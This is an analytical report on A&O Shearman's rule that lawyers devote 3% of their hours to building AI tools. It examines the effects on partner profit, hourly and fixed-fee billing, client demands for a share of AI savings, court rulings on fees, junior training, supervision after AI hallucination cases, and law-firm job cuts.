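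Full-time engineers also have no clients to interrupt them, and someone is clearly responsible for the software after its launch. Kirkland's advert for an infrastructure director makes that person accountable for the platform's reliability and its management throughout its life. Under the 3% rule, the associate who understands a tool may return to client work or leave the firm. Other firms also seem willing to pay for technical skills. LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) reports that Cooley, an American firm, was recruiting for 14 technology positions, though this doesn't show whether the resulting tools are any better.

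Kirkland's platform will still need maintenance after the $500m runs out. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, argues that continuous reinvestment matters more than the size of the budget. Setting aside a fixed share of lawyers' time each year comes closer to that, provided practices reserve some of it for maintaining old tools.

Nobody has compared tools from the two approaches in a trial, and both firms mix them, though in very different proportions. At 200 hours each, Kirkland's 250 lawyers would supply the equivalent of about 29 full-time lawyers, alongside about 180 technical staff. At A&O Shearman, the equivalent of 120 full-time lawyers will far outnumber the central AI group, though Harvey's and Microsoft's engineers make up part of the difference. If the central group becomes a bottleneck, the firm will have to spend more of its $1.1bn on technical staff, as Kirkland is already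 doing.

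## What the rule means for hourly bills, fixed fees and partner profit

A&O Shearman's partners will pay for most of the 3% rule through lower profit. If clients would have bought every hour that lawyers spend building tools, the firm gives up about $111m in fees a year. Its costs stay the same, so profit also falls by $111m, or about 7% of the $1.6bn it made in the year to April 2026. Each of the roughly 550 equity partners would lose about $0.2m, reducing profit per equity partner (PEP) from $2.9m to $2.7m.

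The partners could live with that, since it would undo only about two-thirds of the latest yearly rise in PEP.

### Why the loss is probably smaller

The partners can lose at most $111m if practices give exactly 3% of their hours and those hours would have earned the firm's average. The loss is smaller if clients would have bought only some of that time, as the table shows.

| Share of the hours clients would have bought | Fees lost per year | Share of profit | Loss per equity partner |
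|---|---|---|---|
| All | $111m | 6.9% | about $200,000 |
| Three-quarters | $83m | 5.2% | about $150,000 |
| Half | $56m | 3.5% | about $100,000 |

The table leaves out the cash part of the $1.1bn commitment. If the cash is only $80m over five years, it takes about another 1% of profit a year. If it is nearly half of the commitment, it takes almost 7% a year, though some of that may be for software the firm already pays for.

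To keep revenue flat, the firm must earn about 3.1% more from each remaining hour (1 ÷ 0.97 = 1.031). On the earlier estimate of $544 an hour, that means $561. The ten largest British firms raised their average rate by 10.5% in 2025, so an ordinary increase would more than cover the gap, but A&O Shearman could have raised its rates without the rule and charged them on all of its hours. Higher rates would make the cost hard to see in the accounts, but the partners would still be worse off than if the same hours had gone to clients. They recover the money only if the tools bring in income the firm would not otherwise have had.

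### One job under two kinds of bill

Suppose a bank asks the firm to review a set of loan agreements. The job takes 100 hours, and the firm charges $1,000 an hour and pays its lawyers $400 an hour (all figures here are invented). The bill is $100,000 and the lawyers' pay is $40,000, which leaves a profit of $60,000 before rent and other overheads.

The practice then builds a tool that cuts the job to 70 hours, a 30% saving. Harvey estimates the same percentage saving for contract reviews with ContractMatrix.

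If the lawyers spend the 30 freed hours on other paying work, this job has to cover only $28,000 of their pay. Under hourly billing, the bank pays $70,000 and the profit on the job falls to $42,000. Under a fixed fee of $100,000, the profit rises to $72,000.

If there is no other work, the firm still pays the lawyers for all 100 hours. Profit is then $30,000 under hourly billing and $60,000 under the fixed fee.

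These figures leave out what the lawyers earn for the firm from other clients. Thirty hours of work for another client at the same rate bring in $30,000 and cost $12,000 in pay, which adds $18,000 of profit. The last two columns of the table include that profit.

| What happens to the 30 hours | Job profit, hourly bill | Job profit, fixed fee | Total profit, hourly bill | Total profit, fixed fee |
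|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool, so the job needs them | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Lawyers do other paying work | $42,000 | $72,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Lawyers are idle | $30,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| The firm employs fewer lawyers | $42,000 | $72,000 | $42,000 | $72,000 |

Under hourly billing at an unchanged rate, the tool doesn't make the partners richer, because at best they get back to $60,000, and only if they find another client for the 30 hours. Under the fixed fee, they gain $30,000 if the lawyers have other work to do and nothing otherwise. A practice that is short of work therefore loses little by building tools, but the hours they save are also worth little to it.

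### Prices, demand and headcount

The bank will probably want a lower price once it learns about the tool. If the firm cut the price by 12%, to $88,000, its profit on the job would still be $60,000, because the job takes 30% less time and pay has fallen to $28,000.

But the partners break even at $88,000 only if the firm employs fewer lawyers and so stops paying for the 30 hours. If the lawyers fill those hours with other paying work, the partners are no worse off at any price down to $70,000. If the lawyers are idle, every dollar of discount comes out of profit. So a busy practice can afford to share much more of the saving with clients than a quiet one, although the quiet one is under more pressure to cut its prices.

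The firm could reach the same $88,000 by charging $1,257 an hour for 70 hours. A client who looked only at the rate would see a 26% increase and complain, even though the bill had gone down.

Pay is a smaller part of the price at A&O Shearman than in this example. On the earlier estimates, the firm earns $544 for each hour and pays its non-partner lawyers $149. If it cut both hours and staff by 30%, it could offer a discount of only 8% before profit fell.

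The rest depends mostly on how much more work clients buy. When a job billed by the hour comes to $70,000, the partners make $42,000 on it, so they need 43% more jobs to earn what they did before and keep the same lawyers busy. Cheaper reviews might bring in some of that work. For example, a bank that used to check a sample of its loans might pay to have all of them checked. But 43% more jobs is a lot to expect from a 30% price cut, especially if clients are learning to do the work themselves.

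If the extra work doesn't come, the firm can save $12,000 a job by employing fewer lawyers. Under hourly billing, the partners would still make $18,000 less profit than they originally did.

The imaginary practice of 100 lawyers gives up 5,100 hours a year to build tools. If clients would have bought all of those hours, the practice must use its tools on 170 fixed-fee jobs like this one, each freeing 30 hours, to break even. Without the tools, those jobs would take 17,000 hours, a tenth of the practice's yearly hours. If clients negotiate away half of the saving, it needs 340 jobs, or a fifth of its yearly hours. Under hourly billing, the practice can't break even however many jobs it does, unless the tools also let it raise its rates or win new clients.

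The time lawyers spend checking the tool's answers could weaken all of these results. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the faster AI makes legal work, the more lawyers have to verify by hand, so the net value is often negligible. If checking took 20 of the 30 freed hours, the job would take 90 hours and the $88,000 would become $96,000. Yuvaraj's argument rests on lawyers' duties to the court and on incidents of lawyers filing invented material, so it is most persuasive for litigation. The Los Angeles trial is evidence against it for document review, because students with the tool finished about a quarter sooner even though they had to check its recommendations.

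### Fixed fees at A&O Shearman

The partners stand to gain most from the rule through fixed fees. LawFuel attributes the 15% rise in the firm's fixed-fee income over two years partly to AI.

Fixed-fee growth averages about 7% a year, while the firm's revenue is flat. Most fees are still hourly, so fixed fees bring in less than half of the firm's $3.7bn revenue, and the increase was worth at most about $240m. The merger may also distort the comparison, because A&O Shearman warned in its first combined results that earlier figures were not comparable. If the two years began before the merger in May 2024, some of the increase could come from adding Shearman & Sterling's fixed-fee clients.

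The partners' return depends heavily on what share of the firm's work has a fixed price, which the firm hasn't disclosed. If fixed-price work takes up a quarter of lawyers' hours, the tools have to free about 12% of the time spent on it to make up for the 3% spent building them. If it takes up a tenth, they have to free 30%. Both figures assume that lawyers can sell the freed hours and that clients don't ask for lower prices.

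LawFuel expects clients to accept an unchanged fixed fee only until they find out how little time the work now takes. A&O Shearman will find it hard to keep that from them, because it wants to design its AI services with clients and advertises the hours its tools save.

### Falcon's flat rate

Wim Dejonghe, once the global senior partner of Allen & Overy, has gone much further. *The death of the billable hour* (Peacock, 2026) reports that he has co-founded Falcon, a law firm that plans to charge a flat €1,000 a month for reviewing six "high-friction" contracts. Another co-founder used to work at Freshfields.

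A client that sends all six contracts pays about €167 for each. That would cover roughly 20 minutes of a lawyer's time at A&O Shearman's estimated $544 an hour, but well over an hour at the $149 an hour that the firm pays its lawyers. Falcon could make money if its lawyers can check each contract in less than an hour and the software is inexpensive. The limit of six protects Falcon from clients who would send fifty, and Falcon earns more per contract from those who send only two or three.

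Falcon also has no hourly income to protect. When its lawyers get faster, its profit per contract rises immediately, whereas A&O Shearman's partners first have to persuade clients to change how they pay. Falcon is therefore a useful test of how cheap routine contract review can become, but much weaker evidence about a large merger or a bank's dispute with its regulator, where a client may be paying for a partner's judgment and for a team that can work through the night. Dejonghe, who has a commercial interest because he sells the alternative to hourly billing, expects new technology to speed up its end.

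### Whether clients get the savings

Some of the largest clients have started asking for a share of what law firms save with AI. Goldman Sachs asked firms how much AI was saving them and wanted part of the benefit, according to 金融界's *摩根士丹利和花旗要求律所降费 分享AI带来的效益* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Citi now invites firms to compete for work and has them state what AI saves. Adam Meshel, Citi's global head of legal affairs, expects the cost of each deal to fall substantially if AI cuts the time lawyers need, and thinks a different way of working could be in place within a year. Eric Grossman, Morgan Stanley's top lawyer, called law firms' current way of charging extremely unstable.

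These demands matter to A&O Shearman because banks are the natural customers for its loan tools. However, they show only what clients want, not what they have obtained. LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026) takes the view that firms have kept the benefit so far. Colliander's *Kunderna vill ha AI-rabatt* (2026), on the Swedish business site Realtid, describes a similar dispute in which in-house lawyers want to see the savings on their invoices, but firms keep raising their hourly rates.

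Clients can pay less even when hourly rates rise. If a firm raises its rate by 10.5% and AI cuts the hours by 30%, the client pays about 23% less. To check whether they are saving money, clients would need to compare the cost of similar matters before and after the firm adopted AI, which is close to what Citi is asking for. No law firm has published such a comparison.

The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026) reports survey findings from October 2026. Clio, which sells software to law firms, found that AI is raising billable hours, while Everlaw, which sells software for legal disputes, found that in-house teams are using AI to cut their spending on outside lawyers. Both findings can be true, because a firm can bill more hours on the work it keeps while clients take other work away.

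Hours could rise if lawyers spend the time AI saves on additional work. Norton Rose Fulbright expects its lawyers to use that time for more strategic work on the same matter, or for other matters, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients*. In the loan example, the bank might still pay $100,000 but get 30 hours of extra analysis. That would benefit a bank that wanted the analysis, but one that wanted a smaller bill would feel that the firm had kept the saving.

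Clients who can't get a lower price can do the work themselves. *Law firms' billing model faces disruption* (Harris-Davison, 2026) describes how companies are increasingly using their own legal teams and AI tools for work they used to send out. This may be a bigger threat to A&O Shearman than discounts. If the bank reviews its own loans, the firm loses the whole $60,000 of profit and has less use for a tool its lawyers spent a year building. The firm can sell the bank a licence for the tool, but that would probably bring in much less than the legal work did.

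### What professional rules and courts allow

Professional rules limit how much of the saving a firm can keep. Under the New York State Bar Association's guidance of November 2026, lawyers can't bill for time that AI has saved them. If the loan review takes 70 hours, a firm billing by the hour can charge for only 70 hours. Clients therefore get the saving automatically, as long as the hourly rate stays the same.

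Fixed fees leave firms more room to profit from AI than hourly bills do, but the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) warns that it may be unreasonable to charge the same flat fee when AI makes a task much quicker. The partners therefore can't count on keeping the full $72,000 of profit, at least in the United States. The opinion doesn't specify how large a discount would be enough. Texas firms face similar uncertainty, because the opinion that Bloomberg Government discusses gave them little guidance on how to account for AI in their bills.

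On 30 October 2026, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered AI and legal fees in *Flux Drive Inc. v. Rong* (McHugh, 2026). Flux Drive and several other plaintiffs had sued in Colorado over stolen trade secrets. The trial court dismissed the claims against three defendants from Illinois because it had no jurisdiction over them. Colorado law makes plaintiffs pay the defendants' legal fees in that situation, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal and two fee awards.

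The first award was for $114,663. Flux Drive argued that the defendants' lawyers had used AI, so their bill should have been lower. According to Colliander's *Krävde AI-rabatt på advokatnotan* (2026), Judge Carolyn McHugh wrote for a unanimous court that the plaintiffs had not shown that using AI made the hours actually worked unreasonable. The court accepted that AI can reduce hours and fees, but said lawyers still have to verify the cases they cite. Law360's *10th Circ. Backs Fee Award In Trade Secret Fight* puts the fees at $183,000, probably because that figure includes the second award, for later work.

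The ruling offers law firms limited reassurance. Flux Drive was paying its opponents' lawyers, so the court did not decide what a client can demand from its own firm. The ruling also concerned hours the lawyers had worked, so it did not permit anyone to bill 100 hours for a job that took 70. Flux Drive lost because it had no evidence, and a future challenger might find some in a firm's own marketing. If a firm advertises that its tool saves seven hours on a contract review, anyone paying its bill can ask whether the bill reflects that saving.

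English courts have been cautious too. A Patents Court judge rejected the argument that one side's budget for disclosing documents should be cut because AI should make the job cheaper, according to Lee (2026), in *AI and Legal Costs*. In November 2026 the High Court let two tenants who represented themselves recover the £1,488 they spent on an AI research subscription, but substantially reduced their claim for their own time.

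The tenants' case is very different from a large firm's bills, but it treats the software as a cost separate from the hours. A large firm could charge the same way. For the loan review, it might bill $70,000 for the lawyers and $18,000 for the tool, which adds up to the break-even price of $88,000. The client could then see what it was paying for and compare the tool's price with that of other software.

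### Whether hourly billing will survive

People who expect AI to end hourly billing argue that a firm that bills by the hour earns less from a job when it works faster, so it has a reason not to improve, and its clients know this. Clients also want to pay less when work takes less time, which puts pressure on the billable hour, according to Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows*. New firms such as Falcon can offer a low fixed price without giving up any existing income.

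But the legal industry has predicted the end of the billable hour for years, as Dawson (2026) notes in *AI Efficiency vs. the Billable Hour*. LawFuel's *BigLaw Spent a Fortune on AI. It Still Bills by the Hour* (2026) reports that large firms still charge by the hour, although law firms' spending on organizing and sharing their knowledge has risen 37.2% since 2021.

Hourly billing has lasted partly because nobody can predict how long some work will take. In a lawsuit, that depends partly on the opponent, and AI doesn't make opponents any more predictable. Suppose the firm agrees a fixed fee of $100,000 for a case it expects to take 100 hours, but the other side fights every point and it takes 200. The lawyers' pay doubles from $40,000 to $80,000, so profit falls from $60,000 to $20,000, and the lawyers can't spend the extra hours on other clients. The firm would have to charge more at the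 outset to cover that risk, and a client whose case settled early would regret agreeing to the higher fee.

The cost of AI can also be uncertain. *Clients pressure firm and in-house lawyers to adopt legal AI* (Carolino, 2026) reports on a survey by DISCO, a legal software company, which found that clients were pressing lawyers to adopt AI but participants were unsure how to predict its cost. A firm that pays for AI by use takes on that risk when it quotes a fixed price.

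Hourly billing will therefore probably shrink unevenly. Reviewing 3,000 similar loans is easy to price in advance, and a tested tool makes the hours even more predictable. A contested takeover or a long lawsuit is likely to still be billed by the hour, perhaps with a cap or a separate price for each stage. A loan finance practice at A&O Shearman could make up for its 3% by charging per loan. A disputes practice must spend the same 3%, but while it bills by the hour it has to make up for that time by winning more clients or charging higher rates for better work.

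## What the rule means for the work of associates, partners and support staff

When a tool cuts a loan review from 100 hours to 70, most of the 30 hours saved are junior lawyers' hours, because they do most of the reading. The 3% rule gives some of them the new job of telling the tool what to look for and finding out where it goes wrong. The rule is a month old and nobody has observed its effects, so the available evidence comes from other firms and from legal work with AI in general.

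### From reviewing to specifying and checking

To find out which of its 3,000 loans a bank can transfer, an associate without a tool opens each agreement, finds the clause on transfers, decides whether the borrower has to consent and enters the answer in a spreadsheet. Most of the legal thinking happens in the first few dozen agreements, and the rest of the work is repetition.

An associate who specifies a tool has to write its instructions before reading most of the documents. One agreement might say that the borrower can't unreasonably withhold consent to a transfer, while another might let the bank transfer the loan freely to a company in the same group. A human reviewer would deal with such clauses as they came up, but the associate has to anticipate them and word the instructions so that a model and a colleague in another office would apply them the same way.

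Checking also differs from reviewing because the associate reads only the agreements that the tool marked as unclear and a random sample of the others. If 60 answers picked at random are all correct, the associate can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 3,000 are wrong, but there could still be almost 150 mistakes. Lowering that limit to 1%, or 30 loans, takes roughly 300 checks. This is closer to an auditor's work than to what most lawyers trained for, and a partner still has to decide how many mistakes the bank can tolerate.

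### How juniors learn

Junior lawyers have traditionally learned by doing the same task many times. *The AI Leadership Challenge in Law*, a study by the consultancy Positive Group with researchers from Harvard Business School and elsewhere, warns that AI is breaking this "repetition loop". ITEdgeNews reports that juniors move on to advisory work before they have developed the instincts for it, and that they have less reason to look at the original sources when AI has already produced a draft. Anna Sutherland, a partner at Herbert Smith Freehills who took part in the study, said the challenge was to make sure juniors still build solid foundations.

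The study is also behind the warning London's law firms received in June 2026. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *City law firms 'sleepwalking into a crisis' over AI overreliance*, reported that firms were treating AI as a definitive authority when they should treat it as a collaborative tool. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* goes further and says dependence on machines is already impairing professional judgment, particularly among juniors.

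The study can't support a claim that strong. Its researchers interviewed 16 senior leaders of commercial law firms, including A&O Shearman, in September and October 2025. Such interviews are good evidence of what leaders fear, but they don't measure whether juniors have become worse lawyers. Positive Group also has an interest in the finding, because it specializes in changing people's behaviour at work.

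There is little other evidence of skill loss. Hilborne (2026), in *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors*, reports a survey in which 83% of lawyers were concerned about AI's mistakes and fabrications and one in ten were dependent on it. This concern may be reassuring, since a worried lawyer is more likely to check AI's work. In the Minnesota trial, some students made a memo worse by revising it with AI, but the researchers did not measure how years of using AI affect a lawyer. A firm could test for this by asking second-year associates to review a few contracts without AI and comparing their results with those of associates who trained before the tools arrived.

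The best reply to the worry is that writing rules for a tool also teaches the law. An associate who has to define "consent" for 3,000 loans must understand why lenders and borrowers fight over it, something the two-hundredth routine review may not teach. But this works only for someone who has seen enough loans to know what can go wrong, and a first-year associate might just type up a partner's explanation.

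Preparing the correct answers for testing a tool also requires some of the repetitive work juniors used to do. If a practice did 564 loan reviews, as many as the Los Angeles researchers needed for their cases, 12 juniors would read 47 agreements each. At two hours an agreement, each junior would spend 94 hours reading closely without AI. They would also see where two colleagues had answered differently and how a senior lawyer settled the disagreement, which is more feedback than juniors usually get on a document review.

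The following year's juniors would benefit only if the practice built another tool or prepared a new set of documents. A&O Shearman has not published a plan for the training changes it promised, so it is unclear whether practices will use the 3% this way or give the sample to whoever is cheapest.

### Junior hiring

The rule could reduce the number of juniors a practice needs. As a rough example, suppose the imaginary practice of 100 lawyers has 40 juniors who each spend half of their 1,700 billable hours on reviews, or 34,000 hours in total. A tool that saves 30% of that time frees 10,200 hours, the work of six people. The 3% rule takes up 5,100 hours, the work of three. If clients don't send more work, the practice needs three fewer juniors, and it could avoid redundancies by not replacing those who leave.

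There is little evidence that large law firms are already doing this because of AI. Bloomberg's *AI-Led Job Losses Bite for London’s Coders, Lawyers and Analysts* (2026) mentions lawyers in its headline, but its opening figures are for finance analysts. One recruitment website had around 80 London vacancies for them in June 2026, down from more than 350 four years earlier. However, 2022 was an exceptionally strong year for hiring in Britain, and the figures don't cover trainee solicitors.

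Any effect of the rule on trainee numbers will also appear late. London firms usually recruit trainees about two years before they start, so most trainees joining A&O Shearman in 2027 got their offers before the firm announced the rule.

### Who is responsible for the advice

A&O Shearman's lawyers can delegate reading and drafting to a tool, but they remain responsible for all legal advice, according to the firm's statement in Chronicle.lu. The internal committees that oversee AI can decide whether a loan tool is safe enough to use, but they can't check what it finds in each agreement, so the lawyers on the matter have to do that.

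A case involving another large firm, Pinsent Masons, shows how this can fail. In *Cork v Smith* (2026), the firm made a routine insolvency application of a kind that judges nearly always decide without a hearing. UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) explains that a junior lawyer researched a point with AI, which invented the text of an insolvency rule. The firm then misled the court in two letters.

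Senior lawyers approved the letters without knowing that the junior had used AI, according to New Law Journal's *NLJ this week* (2026). The judge, who had access to the chat transcript, found that the system wrote like an "intelligent human being" even when it was plainly wrong. The system had displayed repeated reminders to check the legal sources, the Law Gazette reported. Pinsent Masons referred itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales. Three of the firm's solicitors, from partner to junior, face enquiries.

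Michele DeStefano, a law professor at the University of Miami who has interviewed more than 40 senior legal professionals about AI, told Legal Business that a lot of such errors are "just bad lawyering". She has a point, because lawyers had to read the cases they cited long before AI. But supervisors know to check a clumsy draft more closely, and AI removes that clue by making the writing smoother. Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026) argues that supervision in many firms has changed little since AI arrived.

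Courts and regulators are making the people in charge more responsible for how AI is used. In June 2025 the High Court said that law firm partners must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure everyone understands their duties when using AI, according to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025). The barrister Charanjit Singh has since counted more than 60 British cases that cited false authorities generated by AI, New Law Journal reports. The SRA issued new guidance in summer 2026, and *‘Shocked it has taken them so long’* (Cox, 2026) collects specialists' reactions to it.

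The 3% rule reduces one of these risks and increases another. A partner is more likely to know about a tool that the practice built, and its answers can link to the page they came from. But colleagues may trust it more because an expert at their own firm wrote its rules. The false rule at Pinsent Masons ended up in two letters, whereas a mistake in a shared loan tool could affect every bank that uses it. The practice would need to correct the mistake only once, though.

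Clients are unlikely to accept less checking in return for a lower price. Legal Futures' *AI leading to “radical shift” in client expectations* quotes one law firm leader in the Positive Group study, who said clients want firms to use AI but expect everything "human-validated, cheaper, and with full liability". The associate's checks are therefore part of what the client is buying, and a firm that cuts back on them to save time takes on the risk itself.

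### Partners and their expertise

A partner is valuable partly because she is hard to replace. Banks and colleagues call her because she remembers how lenders settled the same argument last year. Once her checklists and preferred compromises are in a tool, an associate in Singapore can answer routine questions of this kind without her.

A&O Shearman is open about this aim. In the firm's statement announcing its agents with Harvey, David Wakeling said it had put its lawyers' "brains in our tech stack". LawFuel's *BigLaw's AI Arms Race* (2026) reports that Kirkland's chair, Jon Ballis, similarly described his firm's platform as a way to deploy the "collective intelligence of our institution". Francesca Bennetts says some of A&O Shearman's former sceptics have become passionate advocates who encourage their juniors to use AI. She helps run the group that builds the tools, though, and doesn't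 say how many sceptics changed their minds.

The effect on a partner's standing depends on what she is known for. If she built her reputation on difficult problems, a tool could make her known in more offices, and colleagues would bring her the questions it couldn't answer. A partner valued mainly for quick answers to common questions has more to lose.

Her pay could also rise or fall. She gets a share of whatever her tool earns in other practices, but her own client billings look weaker in the year she builds it, and the credit she gets in her review for reusable material may not make up for that.

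Partners can still take their knowledge to a rival. *Weil takes A&O Shearman fund finance leader in latest City push* (Peacock, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the American firm Weil hired the co-head of A&O Shearman's global fund finance practice, which deals with lending to investment funds. Rivals hire such partners mainly for their clients and reputation, which partners keep even after writing a checklist.

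If a practice keeps a usable version of a partner's expertise in an AI tool, the firm loses less when she leaves, so her threat to leave gives her less leverage when she negotiates her pay. This matters at A&O Shearman because it has lost so many partners since its merger. But the firm's advantage fades, because the practice soon needs another expert to keep the tool up to date.

### Who owns a tool when its author leaves

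A&O Shearman treats the tools as its own property. It licenses them to clients as online software, according to its page on artificial intelligence, which it could hardly do if each author kept the rights. It has not published the terms that apply when a lawyer who helped build a tool leaves the firm.

Associates are employees, and under British copyright law an employer generally owns what its employees write as part of their job unless the two have agreed otherwise. Equity partners are usually not employees, so their rights depend mostly on the partnership agreement. That agreement is private, but a large firm's probably covers who owns such work.

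Copyright protects the wording of a checklist and the code of a tool, but not the legal knowledge behind them. A partner who leaves can therefore write a new checklist for her next firm, as long as she doesn't copy the old one or use clients' confidential information. Because A&O Shearman sells some of its tools to other law firms, her new firm might already subscribe to one that contains her advice.

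### The London job cuts of May 2026

On 7 May 2026, six months before it announced the rule, A&O Shearman confirmed that it was cutting business services jobs in London. The cuts affected around 20 roles in finance, marketing and IT, and apparently no partners or other lawyers, according to Global Legal Post's *A&O Shearman cuts business services roles in London*. That was under 1% of the firm's about 3,000 non-lawyers.

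The firm did not give AI as a reason for the cuts. Its spokesperson said that two years of investment in central business teams, "as well as in technology and data", had created some roles, reshaped others and led to limited cuts in some areas. Global Legal Post added the connection with generative AI as background. Legal Cheek's *A&O Shearman to cut business services roles in London* gives investment in technology as one of the reasons, which is a fair reading of the statement. Above the Law (2026) treats the cuts as further streamlining after the merger and doesn't mention AI as a cause.

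Other large firms have been more direct, as the table shows.

| Firm | Jobs cut | Whether the firm named AI |
|---|---|---|
| A&O Shearman, May 2026 | About 20 in London business services | No, only "technology and data" |
| Baker McKenzie, announced February 2026 | Business services roles, with estimates from dozens to hundreds | Yes |
| Clifford Chance, November 2025 | About 50, or 10% of UK business services | Not in its public statement, but reportedly to staff |
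| Freshfields, September 2025 | Paralegals in Manchester | Yes, according to Global Legal Post |

A Baker McKenzie spokesperson told RollOnFriday that the firm had reviewed how it works, "including through our use of AI". In its public statement, printed in Legal IT Insider's *Clifford Chance to cut around 10% of business services roles in London*, Clifford Chance mentioned only its strategy and changes to roles, but Legal Cheek reports that the firm told staff that greater use of AI had contributed to the cuts. A&O Shearman's silence about AI therefore doesn't prove that AI played no part.

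Firms can also exaggerate AI's role in job cuts, because blaming AI sounds better than saying they hired too many people. Legal IT Insider reports that the research company Gartner found employers attributed less than 1% of job losses in 2025 to productivity gains from AI.

The 3% rule applies to legal practices, so it doesn't give finance, marketing or IT staff any time to build tools for their own work. Some of these staff may get new jobs testing and maintaining the practices' tools. Paralegals' work is more at risk, because the tools are meant to take over the first reading of documents, much of which paralegals do.

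### Whether lawyers are building their replacements

Patrick Mischo, who runs A&O Shearman's Luxembourg office, expects lawyers' judgment and client relationships to "matter more, not less" as AI changes their work. He calls law "a people business" and says the firm is including everyone in the change. Soon after the merger, Wakeling similarly told Microsoft that there would always be a lawyer who is "augmented, not displaced".

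LawFuel argues instead that the firm is asking its lawyers to build technology that could eventually make many of them unnecessary. *Susskind* (Rose, 2026) reports that Richard Susskind, a professor who has written about technology and the law for decades, thinks lawyers are wrong to believe that the need for human judgment will stop AI from taking over most of their role.

Both sides could be right, because Mischo is talking about the value of judgment and LawFuel about the number of lawyers. If a practice shrank from 100 lawyers to 60, each remaining lawyer's judgment would probably matter more, but 40 jobs would be gone. Mischo and Wakeling also speak for a firm that needs its lawyers to cooperate, and neither has promised to keep a particular number of jobs.

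The firm could test Mischo's claim by recording how often lawyers change a tool's answer and whether the change was right. If they changed 10% of the answers on loan transfers and a senior lawyer agreed with nearly all the changes, their judgment would clearly be improving the answers. If they changed 1% and were wrong half the time, the client would be paying for a check that hardly improved the work. In the Los Angeles trial, students with the tool did better than the tool alone on most questions, which supports Mischo's claim for now, but a stronger model could narrow that gap.

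Staffing figures would show whether lawyers are building their replacements. The baseline is revenue of roughly $925,000 per lawyer and the 33 promotions to partner that A&O Shearman reported for the year to April 2026. If revenue grows over the next five years while the firm recruits fewer trainees and promotes about as many partners, LawFuel's prediction will look right, at least for juniors. It would suggest that cheaper reviews had brought in enough new work to keep people busy if trainee recruitment held steady as revenue grew. The number of training places the firm offers in 2027 will be an early sign, because most of those trainees won't start until 2029 and the firm has to decide two years ahead how many it will need.
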